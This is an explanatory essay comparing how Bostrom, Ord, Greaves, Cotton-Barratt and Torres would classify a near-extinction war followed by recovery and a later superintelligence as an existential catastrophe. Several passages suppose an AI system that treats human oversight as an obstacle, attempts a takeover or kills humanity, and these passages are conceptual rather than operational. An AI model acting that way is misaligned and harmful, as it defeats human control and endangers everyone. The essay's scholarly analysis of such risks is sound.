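# Near-extinction, recovery and a later superintelligence: what counts as an existential catastrophe in definitions and forecasts

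## What is the case, and why is it hard to classify?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects, by extinction or otherwise. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would clearly qualify. It is much less clear whether the term applies if humanity almost dies out, recovers, and centuries later builds a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Philosophers, forecasters and people who work on preventing disasters all use the term, but Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that they have no uniform account of what makes an event an existential catastrophe.

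In the case considered here, a nuclear war between the great powers in 2050 and the famine after it leave 8 million people alive, about one in a thousand. The study *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* describes how survivors might live in small, isolated communities, without global trade, and have to rebuild on their own. Over the next three and a half centuries, their descendants regain roughly today's level of technology, which is what "recovery" means here, and in 2400 they build a superintelligence.

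In the good-recovery case, the superintelligence helps people end poverty and disease, and civilisation flourishes for as long as the universe allows. In the bad-recovery case, it kills the survivors' descendants or leaves them permanently powerless, and puts nothing of comparable worth in their place. The no-recovery case diverges earlier, because advanced civilisation never returns. The survivors have children and grandchildren, but in 2400 there are only a few million farmers and herders, and no superintelligence.

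The case assumes a severe death toll. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the modelling of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 5 billion people could die in a war between Russia and the United States, while Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects. Even 5 billion deaths would leave some 3 billion people alive, whereas near-extinction here means that at least 90% of people die but the remaining population can still reproduce. By one estimate in the same review, losses on that scale have occurred regionally, when diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. If the war seems too extreme, an engineered pandemic could replace it without affecting the classification. The survivors' chance of recovery is a separate, empirical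 question.

In all three versions, the war in 2050 destroys the same cities and kills the same people, and the ruins in 2051 are the same whichever ending follows. If the war is an existential catastrophe in one version and not in another, the difference comes from events centuries later, or from what people could reasonably expect at the time.

### The basic terms

Existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example. Millett and Snyder-Beattie modelled pandemics that might arise from certain research, and assumed that each had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Other researchers could not be sure whether that meant one extinction in ten thousand pandemics, or one pandemic in ten thousand that carried some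 risk of extinction. In the story, everyone alive in 2049 faces existential risk because a war might come and might end humanity, but whether the war that follows is an existential catastrophe is a separate question.

Extinction is narrower and means that no humans are left, and no successors that we would count as continuing humanity. Successors matter over long periods because our descendants may evolve or engineer themselves into something else. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses "human civilization" for any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, even one led by robots. By that definition, the people of 2400 belong to our civilisation, however strange we might find them. Extinction can also be delayed. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe could leave some people alive but unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.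 The 8 million in the story can do both, so the war does not cause extinction.

A global catastrophe is a very large worldwide loss of life, whether or not humanity recovers. Proposed thresholds vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The war of 2050 passes all of these, so it is a global catastrophe. It is not extinction, and of the three labels, only "existential catastrophe" is open to reasonable dispute.

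The story also assumes that a superintelligence could determine the long-run future in a way that earlier inventions did not. A system far better than any government at planning and inventing could prevent others from changing its course, and software does not grow old as a ruler does. The aims of the system or its owners might therefore persist. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that if those aims leave no room for people, the system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and drive humanity extinct out of indifference, for example by altering the environment on a large scale. *The Problem*, a document that argues for a strong policy response to AI, calls it lethally dangerous to build superintelligences with the wrong goals.

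The case assumes that superintelligence confers great power but leaves open how people or machines use it. The outcome could be bad even if the system stays under human control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger lies in the raw power that superintelligence would confer and in the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. The same power could also serve good ends. Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among possible existential eucatastrophes, events that raise humanity's prospects about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers them. All of this is contested, and many leading AI researchers think that a loss of control ending in extinction is highly unlikely.

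### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether the story contains an existential catastrophe may be asking whether one happened at all, which event it was, or which cause and date a forecast should assign to it.

In the good-recovery case, it is unclear whether an existential catastrophe happened. By 2500 civilisation is flourishing. The recovery does not undo the billions of deaths in the war, but humanity's long-term prospects look as good as they ever did. The war can then be seen as a terrible interruption, though in 2051, with a few million hungry people scattered over a ruined planet, one might have said that most of the future had just become doubtful. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Existential catastrophe* counts a global collapse as existential only if it is irreversible, and otherwise as just a global catastrophe. That condition still leaves some room for argument,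 because a collapse may look almost certain to be permanent and then turn out not to be.

In the bad-recovery case, hardly anyone would deny that humanity lost its prospects, but there is a dispute over which event was the catastrophe. The superintelligence of 2400 is an obvious candidate, since things were going well until then. The war is another, since it had already brought civilisation down once, and without it the people of 2400 would never have existed or built that particular machine. One could also count two existential catastrophes, or treat the whole period from 2050 to 2400 as a single slow one. Convergence Analysis argues that an existential catastrophe can be slow-moving and need not look like a catastrophe to the people living through it.

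Greaves uses an example to distinguish being a catastrophe from causing one. Suppose you help somebody across the road, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later this leads to a permanent totalitarian regime. It seems odd to call the help itself an existential catastrophe, and more natural to say that a harmless event caused one. The war of 2050 is far from harmless, but it too may have led to an existential catastrophe, the machine of 2400, without being one. Greaves objects to judging each event only by the harm within it, which in this case would count only the war's own dead. That rule would also exclude standard examples such as early extinction, where most of the loss is the future that nobody lives to see.

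Attribution, the choice of cause and date, can be separate from the choice of event. If a man dies of pneumonia three weeks after a car crash, a coroner may still attribute his death to the crash. Likewise, someone can hold that the existential catastrophe took place in 2400 but attribute it to the nuclear war, because the war left a poorer and more reckless society that went on to build the superintelligence. Forecasters need to be specific about this, because a question about the probability of an existential catastrophe before 2100 covers the war but not the superintelligence, which comes three centuries later. If the question also names a cause, the answer depends on whether the catastrophe is attributed to nuclear war or AI.

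Even when the cause of a catastrophe is clear, its date may not be. Greaves describes a dictatorship that takes over the world and that advanced AI makes permanent. Only the inner circle knows it is permanent, so everyone else keeps hoping for a successful revolt. Her intuition is that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that people who later discover the truth are learning about a past event. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, puts the date that matters before the takeover, at the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. One of his examples is a superhuman system that is still confined, at a time when nobody knows how to give it safe aims and rival groups are about to build their own. The outcome is already settled at that point, even though it may take years for any AI to conquer the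 world.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom both Kokotajlo and Convergence Analysis quote, uses the same rule for catastrophes with delayed effects, such as climate change. In the bad-recovery case, the rule might give 2390, when rival states began a race that none of them could stop. It would give 2050 only if the war had already settled the outcome. The no-recovery case is also hard to date, though less so. The war itself may have put recovery out of reach, or the survivors may still have had a fair chance until the last people who could read an engineering manual died. Kokotajlo also allows that influence over the future may be lost gradually, in which case no single year is right.

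### Agreement on the facts does not settle it

People can agree about what happened and still answer these questions differently. Imagine two readers, Ada and Ben, who know everything about the story. They agree on the number of dead, on how the machine of 2400 worked and on what it did. They also agree that in 2051 the survivors had an even chance of ever regaining modern technology.

If they learn that the story ends well, Ada says that no existential catastrophe took place, because humanity kept its long-term future. Ben says that the war of 2050 was one, because it halved the chance of that future, even though humanity was lucky later. If they learn that the story ends badly, Ada says that the catastrophe was the machine of 2400, while Ben says that it was the war, and perhaps the machine as well. They disagree because Ada classifies events by what they actually lead to, while Ben classifies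 them by how they change humanity's prospects at the time, not because either of them is missing information.

A third reader, Carla, might agree with Ada about the good ending for a different reason. She thinks that 8 million survivors were practically certain to recover, so the war barely changed the long-term prospects even in 2051. She and Ben disagree about a matter of fact, which evidence on how societies rebuild could resolve. But Ada and Carla would both say "That war would not be an existential catastrophe," and a listener could not tell without asking whether the speaker was expressing a belief about recovery or a choice about language.

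The case is also hard to classify because some definitions depend on values. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts an objective definition, based on whether our species survives, with a thoroughly normative one that refers to the future development of intelligent life. Under the first, we need to know little about the war beyond the fact that 8 million people survived. Under the second, we also have to say what would make a future desirable, and two people could disagree about the good-recovery case because one admires the civilisation of 2500 and the other finds it shallow.

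The whole story can be described without the disputed term. Baum and colleagues sort long-run futures into kinds of trajectory, including catastrophe and technological transformation trajectories, and note that some futures fit more than one kind. The path from 2050 to 2400 and beyond is a catastrophe followed by a transformation, which could be good or bad. That description is accurate and may be enough for a historian, but a forecaster can't use it to decide how to classify the case.

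### A failed AI takeover in place of the war

In another version of the case, a group of AI systems tries to seize control of the world in 2050. People stop them, but the fighting and the collapse of food and power supplies kill almost everyone. As before, 8 million people survive and their descendants build a superintelligence in 2400, with the same possible endings.

People could plausibly survive such an attempt. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works on national security, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy for an AI to kill everyone. An attempt that fails might still leave very few people alive.

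In the takeover version, "AI risk" could refer to either of two machines, built 350 years apart by different people and probably with different methods. In the nuclear version, attributing the catastrophe to 2400 instead of 2050 changes the cause as well as the date, so two people who disagree will notice when they compare their lists of causes. In the takeover version, both lists include "AI", which hides the disagreement about the date. The date matters because preventing the first disaster requires work on the AI systems of the coming decades, while someone worried about the second might do better to store technical knowledge where survivors could find it. In the good ending, AI nearly destroys humanity in 2050 and then secures its future in 2400.

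The boundary between the two versions is not sharp either. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review lists more powerful offensive warfare and military escalation among the ways AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. If AI systems helped turn a border crisis into the nuclear war of 2050, the original story would also begin with an AI-related disaster. A forecaster who keeps separate totals for "nuclear" and "AI" would then have to decide where to count the war, even before considering the superintelligence of 2400.

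## What do definitions based on outcomes and lost potential say?

Greaves reports that most of the literature on existential risk defines an existential catastrophe by the potential humanity loses. The best-known definitions of this kind come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose adverse outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". In 2013 he published the wording that writers now cite most, which defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". Both definitions describe the risk. Greaves adapts the 2013 wording to define an existential catastrophe as the extinction or destruction itself.

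Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction without naming it, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord uses "potential" to mean all the futures that humanity could still bring about, including achievements for which nobody has yet invented the means. He compares it to a child's potential for a wonderful life, which the child could lose through an accident or a lack of schooling.

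Greaves also gives an outcome-based definition that avoids the word "potential". It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that "brings about the loss of a large fraction" of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It can include the welfare of animals, but not the pleasures of aliens who never hear of us. She considers this definition reasonable but prefers one based on expected value.

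### Bostrom's classes and the three endings

In 2002 Bostrom called a global risk "endurable" if humanity could recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and "terminal" if it would annihilate humanity or cripple it irreversibly. He counted only global, terminal risks as existential. His examples of endurable risks include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. The war of 2050 is far worse than either, but in the good-recovery case it is also endurable, because humanity recovers.

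He then sorted existential disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a civilisation with abilities far beyond ours. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and permanently loses the things we value.

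Bostrom's 2013 paper has plainer headings, which depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology that could feasibly exist:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse without recovering, level off, or collapse and recover over and over again.
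- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

The no-recovery case matches Bostrom's description of a crunch, in which a primitive society survives but never regains current technology. Under the later headings, it is an unrecovered collapse. It fits Ord's scheme a little less neatly. He divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, and by collapse he means a return to life before agriculture, without cities, writing or law. The farmers and herders of 2400 have not fallen quite that far, but their case still meets his definition of existential catastrophe if humanity can never again do more than farm and herd.

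Ord would treat the war as extinction if the largest surviving group were too small to sustain itself. Estimates of the smallest group that could do so range from hundreds to tens of thousands of people. The eight million survivors far exceed that in total, but they live in small, isolated communities, some of which could die out.

In the bad-recovery case, the catastrophe is the superintelligence of 2400, and its class depends on what the machine does. Bostrom lists a bad superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In his example of a bang, a superintelligence given a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In a shriek, it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. The war falls into none of his classes in this case, because humanity had recovered from it.

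| Definition | Good-recovery case | Bad-recovery case | No-recovery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | No existential catastrophe. The war was endurable. | The superintelligence: a bang or a shriek | The war: a crunch |
| Bostrom's 2013 wording | No existential catastrophe. The loss was not permanent. | The superintelligence: extinction or flawed realisation | The war: permanent stagnation |
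| Ord, 2020 | No existential catastrophe. The war began a dark age. | The superintelligence: extinction or unrecoverable dystopia | The war: destruction of potential through collapse |
| Greaves, outcome-based | No existential catastrophe, if the future is long | The superintelligence, and perhaps the war too | The war |

The last column assumes that the war itself made recovery impossible. If the survivors had a real chance of recovery and lost it in 2200, the catastrophe would be whatever ended that chance.

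Ord discusses a case very close to the good-recovery case, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked people to imagine a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and causes a dark age lasting centuries, after which the survivors rebuild civilisation to its former height. He compared this with a war that kills everyone. Either war would be the worst event in history so far, but only the second would also destroy the future. Ord thinks this difference sets extinction apart. He accepts that a collapse followed by recovery would look dreadful for generations, but thinks that over thousands of years it might seem like one more dark age.

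Two of the 2013 headings complicate this picture. Under subsequent ruination, an existential catastrophe could still follow a good recovery. If the superintelligence of 2400 served people well for a thousand years and then destroyed them, the catastrophe would have happened in 3400. Recurrent collapse is harder to classify. Suppose a second war follows in 2450, then another recovery and another war, until the Earth is no longer habitable. Humanity recovered from every war but the last, so none of the earlier ones did permanent damage by itself, yet the whole series amounts to permanent stagnation. Bostrom's heading covers the series, but Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and says that smaller events could add up to a terrible future without one.

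### The permanence condition

In the good-recovery case, the war does not count as an existential catastrophe because of the permanence condition, which requires that the loss never be made good. Bostrom includes this condition in his wording. Ord does not, but Greaves notes that Ord clearly intends it, and it follows from his idea of potential. In Ord's account, people's choices can close futures off, but no later event can create new ones, so any loss of potential is permanent. If the survivors' descendants rebuild, they therefore show that the war never destroyed humanity's potential, since they could not have restored it.

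Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic example to explain why one might want a definition to require permanence. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century and tortures them all their lives. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of value could equal that of human extinction. But the cases that worry people in practice reduce the value of the whole future, and requiring permanence keeps attention on those.

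She also points out that "permanent" has two meanings. The billions of deaths and the lost centuries are a permanent loss if we count from 2050 onwards, but if we count from 2500 onwards, the future is as good as it ever was. The war fails the permanence condition only in the second sense. In the first, the classification depends on how large the loss is compared with everything that follows. LessWrong's *Existential risk* quotes a calculation by Bostrom in which, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a delay of 350 years matters less than cutting the risk by a 28,000th of a percentage point. The calculation depends on an enormously long future. If civilisation would have lasted only another thousand years, the survivors would have lost about a third of that time.

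The answer also depends on whose good counts. Bostrom considers the view that a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that view, a long delay in reaching a posthuman world would itself be a shriek, because almost all of them would die before it arrived. The war of 2050 would therefore be an existential catastrophe even in the good-recovery case. A peaceful history in which posthumanity arrives eighty years from now would be one too, unless medicine greatly extends life first. Bostrom leaves the question of value open.

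Phil Torres, who wrote the IEET essay on defining existential risk, objects that "permanent" is too strong. If the survivors' descendants lived as herders for a hundred million years before rebuilding, the war would still not count as an existential catastrophe. A definition could instead set a time limit for recovery, such as ten thousand years, but any limit would be arbitrary, and people in 2051 could not tell whether their descendants would meet it.

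This uncertainty affects every definition that depends on the outcome. In 2051 nobody knows which of the three cases they are in. The good-recovery case becomes recognisable around 2400, but the no-recovery case may never be recognisable. Recovery might still come as long as people are alive and able to learn, and only the death of the last of them would rule it out. Greaves makes the same point about a dictatorship that takes over the world and seems certain to last. If there is any chance that it will be short-lived, there is the same chance that its arrival was not an existential catastrophe.

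Definitions based on outcomes can still be used to estimate risk before the outcome is known. Suppose Ada, who classifies events by what they lead to, thinks war is 10% likely and the survivors would have an even chance of recovery. She can put the existential risk from the collapse at 5% and try to reduce it without knowing whether humanity would recover. Bostrom even counts the first test of an atomic bomb as an existential risk, because some people feared at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although we now know that it could not have. By the same reasoning, he could say that the war of 2050 posed an existential risk even if humanity recovered from it.

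### Does the war bring about the bad superintelligence?

Greaves's outcome-based definition has its own difficulty, because one event can cause a loss by leading to another event. In the bad-recovery case, humanity loses nearly everything in 2400. If the war of 2050 caused that loss, the war also counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let N be the value of humanity's future without the war, W its value with the war, and X its value if everyone had died in 2050. As a fraction of the value that extinction would have destroyed, the loss from the war is (N − W) / (N − X). In the good-recovery case, W is close to N, so the fraction is close to zero. In the no-recovery case, W is close to X, so the fraction is close to one if N is high.

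W is also close to X in the bad-recovery case, but the story gives no value for N, and nothing that happens between 2050 and 2400 can show whether N is high or low. If humanity would have flourished without the war, N is high, and the war was followed by the loss of almost everything. If a laboratory would otherwise have built an equally bad machine in 2060, N is low, and the war may have given humanity some extra centuries.

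Even with a high N, it is doubtful that the war "brings about" the loss in the relevant sense. In an example from Greaves, helping someone across a road happens to lead to a totalitarian regime. Taken literally, her outcome-based definition makes that help an existential catastrophe. She finds this odd but not obviously wrong. Nobody would have reason to stop people from helping each other across roads, because refusing to help is just as likely to lead to disaster in some equally unpredictable way.

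The war passes the same loose test, since the people of 2400 would not have existed without it. But if someone had not crossed a road in 2049, a different set of people would probably have lived in 2400 too. If that is all "brings about" means, there is no more reason to call the war an existential catastrophe than the road crossing.

Greaves suggests tightening the phrase, for example by requiring that the causal chain hold up under small changes in the starting conditions. In the case of the war, a few missiles might land elsewhere and different families might survive. The war meets the stricter test if nearly all such histories end with a bad superintelligence, while most histories without a war end well. That might be so if exhausted soil and scarce fuel made the new states poor and quarrelsome, whoever founded them. If the ending depended on which of two rival laboratories finished first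 in 2400, a small change could reverse it, and the war would be much more like the road crossing. The comparison with histories without a war matters because safe superintelligence might be too hard for any society to build. The bad ending would then hold up under small changes, but the war would not have caused it.

Greaves suggests a related requirement, that the loss be predictable. An informed observer in 2051 could foresee that a scattered, hungry population might never rebuild, but could hardly foresee what kind of machine its descendants would build 350 years later. So the war would count as an existential catastrophe in the no-recovery case and probably not in the bad-recovery case, although the final loss is about the same. Greaves acknowledges that a definition based on which losses were predictable is already close to one based on expected value, and she thinks it may be more natural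 to adopt the latter outright.

Without the stricter reading, the outcome-based approach can also count the war as good for humanity. Suppose that in 2050 a fatal superintelligence was a few years away, that the war stopped the project, and that the superintelligence of 2400 is safe. Judged by results alone, the war saved humanity's future. Starting it would still not have been reasonable, because nobody could have known it would have this result. A judgment about an event's outcome can therefore differ greatly from advice about what to do.

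### What "potential" means

Ord's definition seems to avoid these problems, because we can ask in 2051 how much potential is left. But the answer depends on what potential is, and Convergence Analysis quotes him as deliberately leaving open how the set of possible futures determines potential. He also leaves the threshold vague, and counts a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe even if "there remains some remote chance of recovery".

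If the survivors have a one-in-a-hundred chance of recovering and do recover, Ord's remark about remote chances implies that the war destroyed nearly all of humanity's potential in 2050, while his remark about dark ages implies that it did not, because humanity recovered. The two remarks are consistent only if a recovery against such odds does not count, or if "potential" means something more exact.

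Greaves examines several ways to define potential precisely. One, which Ord mentions in a note, equates potential with the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because no later event can make an impossible future possible again. For example, if you skip a party where you would have met the love of your life, the future you would have shared may be permanently lost.

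She thinks this reading fails even for extinction, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible under the laws of physics. After the last human died, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. The best possible future would therefore still be as good as before, and extinction would not be an existential catastrophe. One could reply that only realistic possibilities count, but "realistic" has to mean "probable enough", so the definition would then depend on probabilities.

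Greaves's other objection uses an example without exotic physics, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world with technology that will very likely keep it in power until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Greaves thinks this takeover should count as an existential catastrophe despite that chance, but it doesn't count on the best-future reading, because the best future is still possible.

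The same happens with the war. If 8 million survivors have a 1% chance of recovery, the best future still possible in 2051 is nearly as good as the best one possible in 2049, so the war destroys almost no potential. If they never recover, the potential would be lost only when the last chance of recovery disappeared, perhaps when a village school failed in 2300, and that failure would have to be the existential catastrophe. Most people would say the war had done nearly all the damage long before.

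In his note, Ord also considers a reading in which potential is the value we should expect if humanity acts as well as it can. This fits his comparison with a child, who may have great potential even if she seems likely to waste it. Greaves rejects this reading because assuming ideal conduct rules out many of the scenarios people fear, such as a permanent dictatorship, which are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not act well.

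The same problem arises for the survivors of 2050. They might have a 90% chance of recovery if they share food, guard their libraries and avoid fighting, but only a 20% chance given how frightened, hungry people behave. On this reading, the war destroys about a tenth of their potential, even though it cuts their realistic chance of recovery by four fifths. It also would not matter if the war left a reckless culture that later built a dangerous machine, because a perfectly wise humanity would not be reckless.

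Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that "expected value" is the less confusing term. A defender of Ord could answer that ordinary language distinguishes losing an opportunity from wasting it. That distinction is more useful for deciding what to say to the survivors than for judging how bad the war was, because the people most likely to waste the chance of recovery are those the war has left in desperate conditions.

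### If the superintelligence replaces humanity

In another possible ending, the superintelligence kills or displaces every human being in 2400, and then fills the galaxy with beings who lead long and happy lives. In the bad-recovery case, by contrast, nothing of comparable worth follows.

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" seems to cover a later superintelligence. LessWrong quotes the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, as saying that humans replacing themselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. It might be one if the machines' quality of life were far worse than ours.

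Greaves reaches a similar answer by revising the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. Every species must end eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so she adds "premature". Humans might evolve into another species or settle other planets, so the definition can't depend on species or location. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, humans are special because of their intelligence and their high degree of sentience, the capacity to feel. She therefore settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

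By that standard, if the newcomers can think and feel, such life has survived and no existential catastrophe has occurred. Greaves adds that even a machine without feelings could take over without causing one, if it then created large numbers of other beings with good lives. A machine that felt nothing and created no such beings might count as intelligent life under the first half of Bostrom's definition, but it would fail the second half, which requires a desirable future. Ord also counts any new moral agents that humans create as part of humanity, but his examples of a dystopia include a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

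Torres agrees that a definition should not depend on our species. Over millions of years, humans might evolve into a wiser, fitter and kinder species, which Torres calls *Gedanken experimentus*. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, so a definition based on our species would count this welcome change as an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

The Problem of Bad Extinction applies to Bostrom's broader wording. In the example, researchers copy a religious extremist's mind into a computer, and the copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent and destroy humanity because of their beliefs. They then colonise the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived with its potential intact, so under Bostrom's wording no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres thinks one plainly has, and notes that Bostrom would agree. Bostrom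 could reply that a civilisation founded on such a massacre is not "desirable". Torres grants that the example relies on measuring potential as transhumanists do, by things like technology and growth.

Someone who accepts the outcome-based verdict on the good-recovery case has some reason to accept it here too. In both cases billions of people may die and an immense good future follows. The cases differ in whether the people who enjoy that future are descendants of the survivors. Ancestry makes no difference from the impartial standpoint that Greaves adopts. Torres wants ancestry to matter if we care about it, and tentatively proposes that the victims of an existential catastrophe be either our current population or any future population that we care about.

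This solves both problems, but the classification then depends on who "we" are. A reader today might care more about the happy newcomers than about the people of 2400, whom she will never meet and who may be just as strange to her, but the people of 2400 would be unlikely to agree.

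## What do definitions based on expected value say?

Definitions based on expected value classify the war of 2050 by its effect on humanity's prospects, whichever ending follows. The expected value of the future is the average value of the ways it could go, weighted by their probability. If a flourishing future is worth 100 and has an 80% chance, and the only alternative is worth nothing, the expected value is 80. A disaster that cuts the chance to 8% lowers the expected value to 8, even if the flourishing future arrives in the end.

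*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposed a definition based on expected value five years before Ord's *The Precipice*. Its argument starts with a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took over, but if only extinction counted, the eruption would be the catastrophe. Bostrom's definition handles this case well because the takeover permanently destroys humanity's potential.

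Cotton-Barratt and Ord then add a slight chance of escape, which makes it unclear whether the takeover meets Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to say that the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as before. But if it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss was not permanent. The two conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

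On this definition, one existential catastrophe can follow another. Suppose the takeover cuts the chance of a flourishing future from 80% to 8%, and a century later the regime crushes the last resistance and cuts it to almost zero. The second loss is much smaller in absolute terms, but it removes nearly all of the remaining chance. If people overthrow the regime instead, expected value rises again. A large enough rise is an existential eucatastrophe, a term that Cotton-Barratt and Ord adapted from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They think the origin of life was probably one, because it may have made the planet's future far more promising.

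Like people living under the regime, the survivors of 2050 have lost much of what humanity could expect in 2049, but some chance of it remains. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much chance remains.

### Greaves's formula

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not say how large a "large fraction" is, or exactly what it means for an event to cause a loss of expected value. Greaves is more exact. In her formula, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

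E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

The symbols mean the following:

- V is the value of a possible history of the world.
- p is a set of probabilities for those histories. It belongs to a particular evaluator at a particular time, and reflects the evidence that person has then.
- E[V, p] is the expected value of V, worked out with the probabilities p.
- C is the event in question, and p_C is what p becomes when we suppose that C happens.
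- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is what p becomes when we suppose that X happens.
- α is the threshold, a large fraction below 1.

The left side is the expected value lost through C, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that would be lost through extinction. C counts as an existential catastrophe if the first loss is more than α times the second. Greaves says α might be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't consider this vagueness a fault, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

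The formula depends on extinction being very bad. If someone expects the future to be no better than extinction, the right side is zero or negative, so any event that lowers expected value at all would count. Greaves acknowledges that events that meet her definitions are very bad only if early extinction would itself be enormously bad.

The probabilities in p are evidential probabilities, which depend on how strongly the evidence supports each possibility and can differ from what the evaluator actually believes. Greaves points out that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone much more pessimistic about humanity's future. If the definition used actual beliefs and simply tracked how they changed, the bad day would count as an existential catastrophe.

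Tracking how the evidence changes would not work either. Nobody is left to receive evidence after human extinction, so the clearest example of an existential catastrophe would fail the test. Greaves therefore takes the probabilities at one time and asks what they become if we suppose the event happens.

### Bad events and bad news

There are two ways to suppose that an event happens. Conditioning discards every possible history in which the event does not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Counterfactual imaging means working out how each of those discarded histories would have gone if the event had happened, with everything before the event unchanged. Philosophers use imaging for puzzles in which an action is a sign of something good but does not cause it.

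The difference matters in Greaves's Secret Lock-in case, in which a dictatorship is secretly permanent. When the public later discovers the truth, she wants this to count only as learning about a catastrophe that has already happened.

An example with invented numbers shows why the method matters. Suppose that, on the public's evidence, the regime has a 20% chance of being permanent. If it is permanent, people have a 50% chance of finding convincing evidence of this. If it isn't, they have a 1% chance of finding equally convincing but misleading evidence. Conditioning on the discovery of such evidence raises the probability of a permanent regime from 20% to about 93%. If a permanent regime is worth nothing, the discovery removes about 91% of expected value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe even at α = 90%.

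Under imaging, the chance that the regime is permanent stays at 20%, because finding a document does not make a regime permanent. In the 80% of cases where the regime could still fall, we suppose that the evidence people find is misleading and the regime can still fall. The discovery therefore does not lower expected value. Greaves prefers this answer, though she does not think the other answer would do much harm. We could make the bad news less likely only by also making good news less likely, so nobody would have reason to spend money avoiding it.

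Readers raised the same problem in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. If astronomers discover a comet on course for the Earth, the expected value of the future seems to fall. One commenter concluded that, by this reasoning, people should avoid looking for existential risks. A reply on the paper's behalf said that the definition uses objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone has discovered, so that such news would not count as an existential catastrophe.

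The same question would arise if survivors of the war sent an expedition to the last great technical library in 2060 and found that it had burned down in 2050. If hopes of recovery depended on the library, the expedition could count as an existential catastrophe under conditioning, whereas under imaging the damage comes from the fire.

### How much does near-extinction cost?

Neither Greaves nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a numerical example of near-extinction, so the one here is illustrative and its inputs are not estimates. Suppose the future has an expected value of 1 just before the war, and a value of 0 if humanity goes extinct or never recovers. Let r be the chance that the survivors' descendants recover, and let k be the expected value of a recovered future as a share of the expected value before the war. After the war, the expected value is rk, so the share lost is 1 − rk. The war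 is an existential catastrophe if that share is greater than α.

| Chance of recovery (r) | Value if recovered (k) | Share lost (1 − rk) | Counts at α = 50%? | Counts at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 14.5% | No | No |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 62% | Yes | No |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 55% | Yes | No |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 91% | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows have the same chance of recovery but differ in how likely a society that regains modern technology is to use it well. k might be close to 1 if the new states are as stable and cooperative as today's. It could be much lower if they are poorer and more hostile to each other, and so more likely to build a dangerous superintelligence.

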